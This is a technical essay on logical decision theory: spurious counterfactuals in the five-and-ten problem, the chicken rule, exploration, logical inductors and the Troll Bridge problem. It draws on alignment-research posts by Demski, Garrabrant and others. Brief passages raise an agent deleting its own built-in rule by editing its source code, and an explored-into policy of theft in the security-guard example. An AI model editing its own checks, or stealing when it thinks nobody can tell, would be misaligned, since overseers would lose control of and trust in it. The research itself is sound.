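With the tie-breaking order reversed, the agent would take the \$5 if PA proved that taking the \$5 yields \$10. But it would then get only \$5, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So PA doesn't prove this, the list contains only the two genuine entries, and the agent takes the \$10. The agent gets the best outcome under both orders, although it has a spurious counterfactual under the original one.

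Fallenstein concluded that the agent either gets the highest possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals, and cousin_it accepted the correction. Patrick LaVictoire, who posts as orthonormal, inferred that we don't need to eliminate all spurious counterfactuals, "only the malignant ones".

The guarantee follows from the argument about the best-to-worst search. If the list contains both the genuine implication about an action and a spurious one, the two give different outcomes, so PA can prove that the agent won't take that action. As before, the agent then gets the best outcome.

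If an agent takes an action because a proof overvalues it, the "if" part of the proved conditional is true and the conditional is false, which soundness rules out. If the agent avoids an action because a proof undervalues it, the conditional is vacuously true. The modal procedure is safe because it settles conflicts between proofs in favour of the higher value. Demski notes that this is an implicit form of the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it won't take an action immediately takes it.

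### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee relies on PA being sound, which we can accept but PA cannot prove. It also requires the agent to determine everything PA proves about its finitely many actions and outcomes. No ordinary program can do this, so cousin_it's agent needs a provability oracle. Real programs have to stop searching at some point, and they may stop before finding the conflicting proof that would have prevented a bad choice.

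The most restrictive assumption is that the genuine implications are provable. cousin_it calls a deterministic problem "fair" if every action implies some outcome and the agent can prove that it does. Sam Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a variant of the five-and-ten problem in which this fails:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
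        if PA is consistent: return 10
        otherwise:           return 0
    otherwise: return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10": return 1
    otherwise: return 2
```

PA is consistent, so it seems clear that action 1 would yield 10. But PA proves that action 1 would yield 0. Let $S$ be the statement "the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0".

1. Suppose $S$. Since the agent does not get 0, PA is consistent.
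2. Since the agent takes action 1, its search has found a proof that action 1 yields 10.
3. PA can check that the search succeeded, so PA proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. In other words, PA proves $S$.
4. A consistent theory that proves $S$ cannot also refute it, so adding $S$ to PA as an axiom gives a consistent theory.

PA with $S$ added therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do this, so PA refutes $S$. It follows that PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". The agent finds no proof that action 1 yields 10, takes action 2, and gets 5.

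This is a harmful error, and the modal procedure would make it too. It would list action 1 as yielding 0 and action 2 as yielding 5, with no better entry. The genuine implication, that action 1 yields 10, would be missing because PA would have to prove its own consistency to prove it. PA also can't prove that the agent won't take action 1, because if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything and the agent would take action 1. Without such a proof, the agent can't derive the absurdly good values that protect it in fair problems.

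Eisenstat says the fault is in step 2, an inference from the agent's action back to the proof search that caused it. The inference is logically valid, but a causal counterfactual would cut the link between an action and its causes, as Pearl's method cuts arrows in a causal graph. Eisenstat concludes that nobody yet has a good equivalent for logical facts.

Garrabrant had conjectured that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B is what would happen if A were true. Eisenstat's example contradicts this. Suppose the agent in his example looks only at proofs up to length $n$. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only in proportion to $\log n$. Any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than $n$, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The conjecture would therefore imply the wrong counterfactual, that action 1 would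 yield 0. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a revised version, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well.

### Telling harmless errors from harmful ones

LaVictoire's moral is much more useful to a designer who can tell which errors are harmful than it is to the agent. The person who would "have to be blind" to take the \$5 is certain of taking the \$10, expects something absurd from the alternative, and gets exactly what they predicted. The agent that takes the \$5 is in the same position with the bills swapped. We can tell that only one of them is making a costly mistake because we know what each bill is worth regardless of who takes it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone who sets up a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and a gap where other agents could go. The agent inside the problem has no such division to consult.

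Examining the proof doesn't necessarily help either, because whether acting on it is a mistake can depend on a part of the world that the proof doesn't use. In cousin_it's example with the long computation, the spurious proof doesn't use the branch of the program that gives 10. If that branch gave 0 instead, the agent could find the same proof, take action 1 because of it, and be right to do so.

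An agent generally can't check whether correcting an error would change its choice, because it would need the correct value, and if it had that there would be no error. The exception is when the agent knows that no outcome could be better than the one it is getting, since then no error about its other options can be making it worse off. The person taking the \$10 knows this. The agent taking the \$5 knows that \$10 is a possible outcome, so it has at least a reason to be suspicious, although it has proved that the \$10 action doesn't lead to that outcome. In most decisions, the agent doesn't know the best possible outcome.

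So the permissive argument works for judging agents that have chosen well, but an agent can't use it to decide which of its own counterfactuals to trust. A designer could remove the need for that decision by preventing the agent from ever proving that it won't take a given action. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* shows that for one class of simple agents, which know the order in which they search for proofs, a version of the chicken rule is the only way to guarantee the best choice.

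## Keeping every action possible: uncertainty, the chicken rule and exploration

If the trouble starts when an agent is sure it won't take an action, a natural remedy is to keep it from being sure. The weakest version leaves the agent some doubt about what it will do. The chicken rule is stronger, and the strongest version makes the agent take every action now and then.

### A little doubt

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that assuming an agent knows every logical truth creates contradictions when the environment can contain descriptions of the agent. Real machines don't know every logical truth, and even one that knows its source code perfectly can't be certain about its hardware. It could therefore give every action a probability above zero, and its conditional expectations would then never be 0/0.

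They could still be absurd. In MIRI's version of the cosmic-ray example, the agent almost always takes the left path and could go right only if a ray had damaged its circuits. Suppose that the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, that the other harm a damaged agent does costs 100, and that the chance of a ray sending the agent right is one in a million. Every case in which the agent goes right is then a case of damage, so

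$$P(\text{damaged} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{0.000001}{0.000001} = 1,$$

and the conditional expectation of going right is 10 − 100 = −90. The agent goes left and gets 5. Making cosmic rays rarer doesn't help, because the top and bottom of the fraction shrink together.

The agent that feared a circuit fault on the bus made the same kind of inference, but it lost nothing because the train was better anyway. This agent loses 5 every time, even though its conditional expectation is correct, since only damage could make an agent with its habits go right. If it usually went right instead, its circuits would be sound in nearly all of those cases, its conditional expectation would be close to 10, and it would keep going right. Either habit therefore sustains itself, and doubt does not move the agent from the worse habit to the better one.

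Uncertainty doesn't block spurious proofs either. MIRI notes that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still run into the usual proof within that 95%. *Musings on Exploration*, a 2018 forum post, points out that conditioning on an unlikely action also magnifies errors. If an agent gives an action probability 0.001, and its probability for "I take this action and disaster follows" is too high by 0.0005, then its conditional probability of disaster is too high by 0.5.

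### How the chicken rule blocks the proof

Benson-Tilsen credits the chicken rule to Vladimir Nesov. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) makes it the first of an agent's three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a value for which PA proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this value". If some action has no such value, give up.
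3. Take the action with the highest value.

Suppose this agent faces the five-and-ten problem and checks the \$10 first. As before, let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the \$5 it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10 it gets \$0".

1. Suppose that PA proves $P$.
2. PA also proves, from the source code of the world, that taking the \$10 yields \$10.
3. The agent can't get both \$0 and \$10, so PA proves that it doesn't take the \$10.
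4. By the chicken rule, the agent takes the \$10.
5. It gets \$10, so $P$ is false.

For the original agent, a proof of $P$ made $P$ true, as Löb's theorem requires, but here it would make $P$ false, so a sound system can't prove $P$. The same reasoning rules out every other wrong value for either action. The agent finds only the values 5 and 10, and takes the \$10.

If PA is sound, the chicken rule never fires, so it never causes a bad action, and the agent still values both bills accurately. The rule also preserves the logical connection between an agent and a predictor. Slepnev's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the world runs the agent's program twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to make the choice. PA proves that taking only the opaque box yields \$1,000,000 and that taking both yields \$1,000, so the agent takes only the opaque box.

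The guarantee depends on an oracle that tells the agent exactly what PA proves. Garrabrant, in the comments on *Decision theory*, warns that an agent with a patchy theorem prover might never prove "I take the \$5" but still prove "I take the \$5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and use that to complete the Löbian argument. The same problem can arise in less contrived ways. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before taking the bill that bears it. From a scan of its circuits, you might prove that it will picture only a 5, and also that if it takes the \$10 it will have pictured a 10. You could then derive anything you like about what happens if it takes the \$10, without having written down that it won't take it. An oracle would report that "I don't take the \$10" follows, but a program that looks only for that exact sentence might miss it.

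Benson-Tilsen also worries that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule if it could edit its source code. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* replies that the agent would have a reason to keep the rule, because it could see that it would lose the ability to reason about the alternatives without it.

### Odd counterfactuals

The chicken rule ensures that, for each action, PA cannot refute the statement that the agent takes it. Any statement that PA cannot refute is true in some model of PA, a structure in which all of PA's axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model. Others contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and some of these encode "proofs" that are not real proofs. So for each action there is a model in which the agent takes it, and what PA can prove about the action's consequences depends on what happens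 in those models.

But the agent takes a rejected action in those models for a strange reason. In any model where the five-and-ten agent takes the \$5, there is a "proof" that it won't, and the chicken rule has fired. This does no harm, because the bill is worth \$5 however the agent comes to take it. It matters in the following problem:

- Action 2 always yields 5.
- Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it yields 0.

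PA doesn't prove falsehoods, so any agent that takes action 1 gets 10. An agent with the chicken rule takes action 2. To see why, let $Q$ be "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that PA proves $Q$ and that the agent takes action 1.
2. If the chicken rule had not fired, the agent would have compared 0 for action 1 with 5 for action 2 and taken action 2. (It can't have found a second value for action 1, since two values would give a proof that it won't take action 1.)
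3. So the rule fired, which means that PA proves the agent won't take action 1.
4. In that case action 1 yields 0, so $Q$ is true.
5. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves $\Box Q \to Q$. By Löb's theorem, it proves $Q$.

The agent therefore values action 1 at 0 and settles for 5. Its counterfactuals are consistent with every proof, and PA gives exactly one value for each action, so the agent has no sign of its mistake. A stronger proof system would avoid this problem, but one can write a matching problem for it. The fault resembles the one in Eisenstat's example, where the inference in PA also runs from the action back to what must have caused it. In Troll Bridge, a similar inference keeps an agent off a safe bridge.

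### From proofs to experience

The chicken rule has probabilistic relatives. Demski's *Troll Bridge* arranges four rules in a sequence:

| Rule | What it secures |
|---|---|
| If you prove that you won't take an action, take it | PA cannot refute any action |
| If an action has probability 0, take it | Every conditional expectation is defined |
| If an action has probability below ε, take it | Experience covers every action |
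| Take each action at random with probability ε | Experience covers every action, using an outside source of randomness |

The first two rules coincide for an agent that gives probability 0 to exactly the statements it can refute. Under the last two rules, the agent actually takes actions it thinks are bad. This is called ε-exploration, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a problem that exploration can fix. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones it can't yet prove or refute. It works like a betting market in which programs trade and prices serve as probabilities. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly and uses such a market to decide, and one rich trader bets that the agent will get \$0 if it takes the \$10. The bet is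 void if the agent takes the \$5. The trader's bets push the estimate for the \$10 down to 0, so the agent takes the \$5. The trader loses nothing and can do the same next time.

With ε-exploration, the agent sometimes takes the \$10 anyway, and the trader has to pay. Over 10,000 rounds with ε = 0.01, this happens about 100 times even if the market's estimates never change. The trader eventually runs out of money, and the agent learns to take the \$10 on all but a small proportion of rounds.

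The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it knew that this was an ordinary round, it could treat exploration rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about what taking the \$10 would yield now. The rule of taking any action to which the agent assigns probability below ε meets this condition, because being confident that it won't take an action makes the agent take it.

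### Actions an agent can take only once

Exploration is dangerous when mistakes are permanent. The examples in *Musings on Exploration* include launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward when already close to the ground. If an agent takes a fatal action with probability 0.001 on each round, its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is $0.999^{10000}$, or about 1 in 22,000.

Exploring less over time doesn't solve this. *Density Zero Exploration*, which writes up an idea of Garrabrant's, considers exploring with probability $1/n$ on round $n$. The rate approaches zero, so the running cost does too, at least when actions have only short-term effects. But the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, so a trader that always bets against a good action still goes broke. Now suppose that exploring means trying the fatal action. The chance of surviving rounds 2 to $N$ is

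$$\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac34 \cdots \frac{N-1}{N} = \frac1N,$$

which also approaches zero. An agent that explored with probability $2^{-n}$ might live forever, but a rich enough trader could then mislead it forever.

Even for harmless actions, an exploration probability of $1/n$ may be too low. If the important decisions fall on rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, the exploration probabilities on those rounds add up to only 1, and the trader can afford to mislead the agent on all of them. The post solves this by spreading exploration so that the agent never stops exploring on any infinite set of rounds that an efficient program could pick out. This makes the conflict with fatal actions worse.

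The same conflict arises outside betting markets. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studies learning agents that are guaranteed to eventually perform as well as possible in whatever environment they face. Such agents have to keep trying everything. Therefore, under one assumption about the environment, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Losing that ability would be a severe handicap for a capable agent in the real world.

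Perhaps an agent can leave the risks of exploration to others. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggests that an agent based on logical induction learns mostly from similar but simpler agents, which it can simulate. A few of these would ruin themselves. The post's author replies that in the standard set-up the agent keeps exploring however much it has learned from others. The post favours having agents explore only when they expect to gain more from the information than they lose by exploring.

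### The security guard

Exploration can mislead an agent even when every mistake is reversible. In another example from MIRI, an agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A theft during exploration might be profitable, because the interviewer can't predict it and may see no point in punishing a random act. If the agent concludes that stealing is profitable and adopts it as a policy, the interviewer will see this and turn the agent down.

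Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles* contains a formal version. Suppose the agent takes \$5 or \$10 and also gets a bonus, which is an illustrative \$100 multiplied by the probability a predictor gives to its taking the \$5. The predictor has no more information than the agent, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. If the agent nearly always takes the \$5, it gets about \$105 a round, but about \$110 when it explores by taking the \$10. It learns that the \$10 is better and switches. The predictor then lowers its probability for the \$5, the bonus disappears, and the agent ends up with about \$10 a round. Exploring by taking the \$5 now yields only about \$5, so the agent's observations give it no reason to switch back.

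CDT would make the same comparison, because it holds the prediction fixed. A defender of CDT can therefore say that the agent's counterfactuals are accurate and that its situation merely rewards a different kind of agent. Someone who thinks the agent should take the \$5 has to say that exploration measured the result of taking the \$10 unpredictably, when the agent needed to know the result of taking it reliably.

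Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) considers making exploration predictable for this reason. But if the agent can predict it too, the guarantee of good estimates disappears. In a prisoner's dilemma, the other player can also exploit predictable cooperation by defecting. Demski suggests exploring over policies instead, such as "cooperate slightly more often than I expect the other player to", and letting an early stage of the agent's reasoning choose the policy. The early stage can't foresee the exploration, but other agents that have thought for longer can. This leaves the choice to a stage that has done little thinking, and Demski can't say precisely how early is too early.

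### Can the exploration be infinitely rare?

In the 2018 discussion under *Decision theory*, Gurkenglas proposed a way to get the benefits of exploration without its drawbacks. The agent chooses a probability $p$ of taking the \$10, and $p$ can't be 0 or 1. It can be infinitesimal, which means above zero but smaller than every positive real number. Events with infinitesimal probability don't actually happen, but their nonzero probability prevents division by zero.

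The agent then looks for a proof that its payoff is a particular linear function of $p$. The true function is $5 + 5p$. Suppose the agent proved the spurious function $5 - 5p$ instead. It would make $p$ as small as it could, say $ε$, and expect $5 - 5ε$, but it would get $5 + 5ε$, so the statement it had proved would be false. Proving the statement no longer makes it true, so the Löbian argument fails.

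Garrabrant replied that this is exploration rather than mere uncertainty, and that it implicitly adds something important. It is as if the agent had an endless private string of random bits and explored only when all of them were 0. If the bits affect nothing except the agent's action, then comparing the cases where they lead to the \$5 with those where they lead to the \$10 shows the effect of the action itself. Garrabrant concluded that private randomness in effect gives the agent a causal counterfactual. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the bits affect nothing else, which an embedded agent may not be justified in making. An environment that also learned from the agent's imagined explorations could reward or punish the agent in one world for what it did in another.

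Garrabrant also questioned the assumption of linearity, using a game of matching pennies. The agent and a predictor called Omega each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if they match. Omega knows the agent's probability $p$ of choosing heads, but not the choice itself. It picks heads if $p$ is below ½ and tails otherwise, so the agent wins with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$. This is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1, and ½ when $p$ is ½. An agent that assumed its probability of winning was linear between $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ would expect to lose whatever it did.

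Gurkenglas answered that each value of $p$ should count as a separate option, and that the payoff is linear in mixtures of those options. The agent then correctly picks $p = ½$. Garrabrant objected that the agent has to find this linear relationship. If it proves that $p = ½$ and that its payoff is 7.5, it knows only one point on the line, and many lines pass through that point. To pick the right line, it must already know how to vary its action while holding the rest of the world fixed.

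In his last example, the agent and a twin with the same source code both face the five-and-ten problem, and a consistency checker gives both \$0 if they take different bills. Gurkenglas's agent disregards proofs about its own action, because there is always a chance that it will do something else. Garrabrant assumes that this agent takes the \$5 if it proves two conflicting payoff functions.

1. The twins run the same program, so the agent can prove that they act alike and that its payoff is $5 + 5p$.
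2. Suppose it can also prove that its twin takes the \$5. Taking the \$10 would then yield \$0, so it proves that its payoff is $5 - 5p$.
3. With two conflicting functions, it takes the \$5, and so does its twin.
4. A proof that the twin takes the \$5 would therefore make the twin take the \$5. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

The self-fulfilling proof is now about another part of the world, which the agent's precaution doesn't cover. Garrabrant suggested two repairs. When functions conflict, the agent could take an action they disagree about, or it could use a proof system that can't prove what it will do. He thought the first repair was very close to the chicken rule, which would make the rest of the proposal unnecessary, and that the second should also start from the chicken rule.

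Gurkenglas replied that the agent can't prove that the twins act alike, since each has its own random bit. They match with probability $1 - 2ε + 2ε^2$, and the expected payoff rounds to 10. This works if the bits are independent and unpredictable. But Gurkenglas had described the bit as one that the machine always sets to "don't explore" but treats as if it might flip. Anyone who can read the twin's program can see that the bit won't flip, so the reply seems to work only if the agent ignores a fact about its twin that it could prove.

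### What is left for the strict view

Fatal actions are especially awkward for the strict view. An agent that considers flying into the ground needs a reasonable counterfactual about it, but exploration can provide one only if the agent actually crashes. Some counterfactuals must therefore come from general knowledge of how the world works. Defenders of the strict view then have to explain why that knowledge still applies when the agent supposes something it is sure won't happen, which is the question that exploration was meant to avoid. The security guard example raises another problem, even where trying an action does little harm, because defenders must also specify whether "if I stole" means a single unpredictable theft or a policy of stealing.

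These problems don't favour the permissive view much either. The agent on the left path and the agent that values action 1 at 0 both choose badly because of what they believe about an action they reject. So does the agent that loses its \$100 bonus, unless CDT is right. Demski regards spurious proofs as much more common than the problems the chicken rule causes, so a designer who dropped the rule would need another way to reject such proofs, perhaps a full theory of what would follow if a program returned something it doesn't return.

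## Troll Bridge: a proof that crossing would be a disaster

The chicken rule protects an agent from spurious proofs, but Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the rule makes another damaging proof possible. Demski describes the problem in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and not crossing (taking a worse route through the stream) is worth 0.

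If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including the sentence that crossing is a good idea. For an agent that acts on proofs in PA, the troll therefore checks whether PA is inconsistent:

```
U():
    if A() = stay:          return 0
    if PA is inconsistent:  return -10
    otherwise:              return 10

A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10":  return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 10":   return stay
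    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 0":   return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 0":    return stay
    otherwise:                              return stay
```

This agent searches from the best outcome to the worst, a method that leads to a good choice in the five-and-ten problem. Mathematicians generally believe that PA is consistent, so the bridge looks safe. But the agent proves that if it crosses, the bridge will blow up.

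### The proof in PA

Gurkenglas gives a short version of the proof in the comments. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved that my own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge blows up.

For the full version, let $Q$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows.

1. Assume that PA proves $Q$.
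2. Assume also that the agent crosses.
3. According to its program, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or proves that crossing yields 0.
4. Either of these conflicts with $Q$, because the agent can't get two different payoffs. So PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. PA then also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", because the "if" part is false. The first line of the agent's search finds this proof and the agent crosses. PA can check this, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
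6. PA has now proved both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. It is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. Discharge the assumption that the agent crosses. What remains is "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", which is $Q$. This still depends on the assumption that PA proves $Q$.
8. Discharge that assumption as well. PA has proved $\Box Q \to Q$ with no assumptions left.
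9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $Q$.

The order of the last three steps matters. Demski's post applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, and a reader pointed out that this is not valid in general. Discharging both assumptions before applying the theorem avoids the problem.

PA can't also prove that crossing yields 10 or 0, because steps 4 to 6 would then produce a contradiction, and PA is consistent. It does prove that staying yields 0, so the agent stays.

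Step 5 uses the chicken rule, which is implicit in this search. As intended, PA can't prove that the agent doesn't cross. But in every model of PA in which the agent crosses, PA is "inconsistent" and the bridge blows up.

### The right choice for this agent, with the wrong belief

It is hard to blame this agent for staying. It acts only on what PA proves, and crossing is safe only if PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that crossing would be a disaster. The agent can't tell whether PA is consistent, so it should presumably be unsure what would happen if it crossed. It also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent, although no action changes the facts of arithmetic. Whether this reasoning is a mistake is disputed, and some readers found it perfectly sane.

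This agent would make the same choice if it had no belief about crossing instead of a false one. If PA proved nothing about crossing, the agent would still find the proof that staying yields 0, and would stay. A defender of the permissive view could therefore class the false belief with the harmless errors in the five-and-ten problem. That defence doesn't work for an agent that can take risks.

### An agent that should be able to take the risk

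Suppose the agent has probabilities and gives probability 0 to anything that PA can refute. It follows three rules:

- If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses.
- If its probability of staying is 0, it stays.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if they are equal.

The troll now blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of the first rule. You might expect the agent to weigh the danger. If it thinks the bridge will blow up with probability $p$, crossing is worth

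$$10(1-p) - 10p = 10 - 20p,$$

so it should cross whenever $p$ is below ½. But a similar proof applies, with $Q$ as before.

1. Assume that PA proves $Q$.
2. Assume also that the agent crosses.
3. It crossed either because its probability of crossing was 0 or because crossing had the higher conditional expectation.
4. The second explanation is impossible. Given a proof of $Q$, the agent gives probability 0 to crossing and getting anything except −10. The conditional expectation of crossing, if it has one, is therefore −10, which is worse than 0.
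5. So the agent's probability of crossing was 0, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. Discharging the second assumption gives $Q$, and discharging the first gives $\Box Q \to Q$. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $Q$.

The agent respects this proof, so its conditional expectation for crossing is −10 and it stays. Here the choice itself looks like a mistake. If PA is sound and the agent gives positive probability to everything PA can't refute, the first rule never applies. The agent could have crossed because crossing looked good, and would have got 10.

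Making the explosion less harmful has no effect. Suppose an explosion lowers utility by only 0.000001. An agent that weighed the risk would cross even if it were 99.9999% sure of an explosion, because the remaining chance of getting 10 would far outweigh the possible loss. The Troll Bridge agent still stays, because step 4 requires only that an explosion is worse than staying. The agent may think the first rule is extremely unlikely to fire, but it has proved that it crosses only if the rule fires, so the probability of an explosion conditional on crossing is 1.

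The calculation resembles the one for the agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. That agent's belief was at least true of its habits, whereas the Troll Bridge agent's only evidence that crossing would be a malfunction is a proof that works because the agent would accept it.

### Changes that don't help

A reader named Stuart objected that the logical version seems to depend on the last line of the agent's program, and that the argument fails if the default is to cross. In the program above, the last line makes no difference, because PA always proves that staying yields 0 and so the program never reaches that line. For agents whose default does matter, Demski proposes a troll that blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses by default, though he hasn't checked the details. Nobody could then accuse the agent of acting as if it controlled PA, but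 it would still reject crossing because it would believe, on circular grounds, that crossing would show that something had gone wrong with it.

The same move works against other changes:

| Agent | The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and ... |
|---|---|
| acts on conditional expectations, stays in a tie | its probability of crossing was 0 |
| acts on conditional expectations, crosses in a tie | its probability of crossing was 0, or there was a tie |
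| also explores at random | it was exploring, or PA is inconsistent |

Demski justifies repeatedly adjusting the troll, which may seem unfair, on the grounds that it always punishes the same thing, which is crossing for any reason other than that crossing is a good idea. Random exploration and tie-breaking are both such reasons. An agent that crosses because it expects to gain from crossing is always safe.

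For the agent that explores, the proof covers a single round. Suppose PA proves that crossing on this round yields −10. The agent then rates staying above crossing, so it crosses only if it is exploring or following the chicken rule. In both cases the bridge blows up. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that crossing yields −10.

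The probabilistic agent was also logically omniscient, since it gave probability 0 to everything PA can refute. One commenter argued that a more realistic agent would avoid the problem, because it could cross without a proof, using only a rule of thumb that gives, say, a 99% chance that crossing yields 10. Demski replied that a proof still settles the question for an uncertain agent. If the agent finds the Löbian argument, it becomes certain of the conclusion and abandons the 99% estimate. The argument applies to any agent that respects the proofs it sees and eventually sees this one.

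Another commenter found a gap in this reply. If "provable" means provable in PA, a limited agent may cross simply because it hasn't found the proof, and step 4 fails. If it means provable by the agent's own limited search, the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski answered that Critch's theorem for proofs of limited length can fill the gap, but only with extra assumptions, because a limited search isn't generally guaranteed to find the right proof. The result is therefore less secure for realistic agents than for omniscient ones.

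### Crossing safely for years, then stopping

In the most frustrating case, the agent learns by logical induction, the betting market over mathematical statements described earlier. It faces the bridge repeatedly and explores occasionally, and the troll blows up the bridge only on exploration rounds. The agent may start with good estimates, cross, and collect its 10 for many rounds. Then it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing, although nothing about the bridge has changed.

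Demski sketches the argument in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a 2017 post. Suppose that by round $n$ the market has a proof that crossing on that round leads to an explosion. If $n$ is large enough, the market's prices reflect the proof, and the agent crosses only if it is exploring. If it does cross, the bridge blows up, as the proof implied. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and from then on the agent avoids the bridge except when it explores.

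The post is mainly about agents that use an early stage of the market to choose a policy for using its later prices. This works in the five-and-ten problem and in several problems with predictors, because the early prices don't yet reflect the facts that would mislead the agent. It doesn't work in Troll Bridge, because the agent eventually finds the proof as long as the first stage gets longer from round to round. Shortening that stage only delays the discovery. Demski had not checked the sketch in detail.

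An ordinary reinforcement learner, which estimates each action's value from past rewards and does no logical reasoning, may or may not learn to cross, depending on its starting estimate. Suppose the troll punishes its exploration too. If it starts by valuing crossing at 1, it crosses by choice, gets 10, and keeps crossing. If it starts at −1, it crosses only when exploring, gets −10 each time, and never learns that crossing by choice is safe. The logical agent, by contrast, ends up refusing to cross whatever it believed at the start.

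Demski could make the reinforcement learner's failure inevitable by having the troll also punish any crossing that a record of successful crossings doesn't justify. But then no agent could build such a record, so refusing to cross would be sensible. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski sets two conditions for a real Troll Bridge problem. The agent must fail whatever its starting beliefs, and it must still seem that the agent could simply have crossed. Demski doesn't think an agent is defective merely because it doesn't reason logically. But a very capable reinforcement learner may come to use logic internally, and one could then ask how that reasoning leads it to cross.

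### Proof-length counterfactuals

Eisenstat devised the problem to refute a theory of counterfactuals, and the story of the troll came later. His original example is the variant of the five-and-ten problem described above, in which action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 yields 5. Subtracting 5 from each payoff and doubling the result gives the payoffs of Troll Bridge.

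The theory was Garrabrant's conjecture about proof length, which has an obvious appeal. If an agent provably won't take the \$5, PA proves both that taking it yields \$5 and that taking it yields \$0. The first proof gets the payoff directly from the program of the world. The second has to show that the agent won't take the \$5 and then derive \$0 from the contradiction, which normally takes longer. So the shorter proof seems to give the payoff the agent would really get.

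In Eisenstat's example it selects the disaster. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues that even someone who distrusts our intuitions about such a strange case should be unsure whether action 1 would yield 10 or 0. It would be surprising if the right theory gave the less intuitive answer with certainty.

The revised conjecture in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* replaces the all-or-nothing comparison with a number. Let $d(B)$ be the length of the shortest proof of $B$ from some chosen premises. The value of $B$ is

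$$v(B) = \frac{d(\neg B)}{d(B) + d(\neg B)},$$

which is close to 1 if $B$ has a much shorter proof than its negation. The premises may contradict each other. For Eisenstat's example, they are that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. From these, a few lines prove that the agent gets 10, whereas proving that it gets something else requires Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If the proofs took 20 and 1,980 lines, the value of "the agent gets 10" would be 1,980/2,000, or 0.99.

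The formula also matches some of how mathematicians reason about impossible suppositions. They can discuss what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because refuting that supposition takes a very long proof, while many of its consequences have short proofs. They can say much less about a supposition with a one-line refutation, and the formula gives none of its consequences a value close to 0 or 1.

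The proposal covered only counterfactuals that an outside observer considers, and made no claim about an agent that chose by this formula. Eisenstat's second counterexample defeated even this limited proposal. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof lengths into a variant of logical induction. The variant gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but only by replacing probability distributions with something more general. Demski regards proof-length counterfactuals as essentially a generalization of the chicken rule, which would explain why they too fail on Troll Bridge.

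### Attempts to get across

The argument about logical induction assumes that a proof of disaster would quickly change the agent's behaviour. *Passing Troll Bridge*, a 2018 post, examines this assumption. In the post, the agent gets 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion. In one version of logical induction, the price of a statement jumps to its maximum as soon as it is proved, and an agent using this version probably ends up refusing to cross.

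The standard version seems vulnerable too. It stops a trader from betting more than it can afford to lose, but a bet on a proved statement can't lose, so the size of that bet has no limit. If a proof appeared that crossing would be a disaster, even a poor trader could bet an enormous sum on it and outweigh all the traders that bet the other way. The agent would then stay off the bridge, as the Löbian argument requires.

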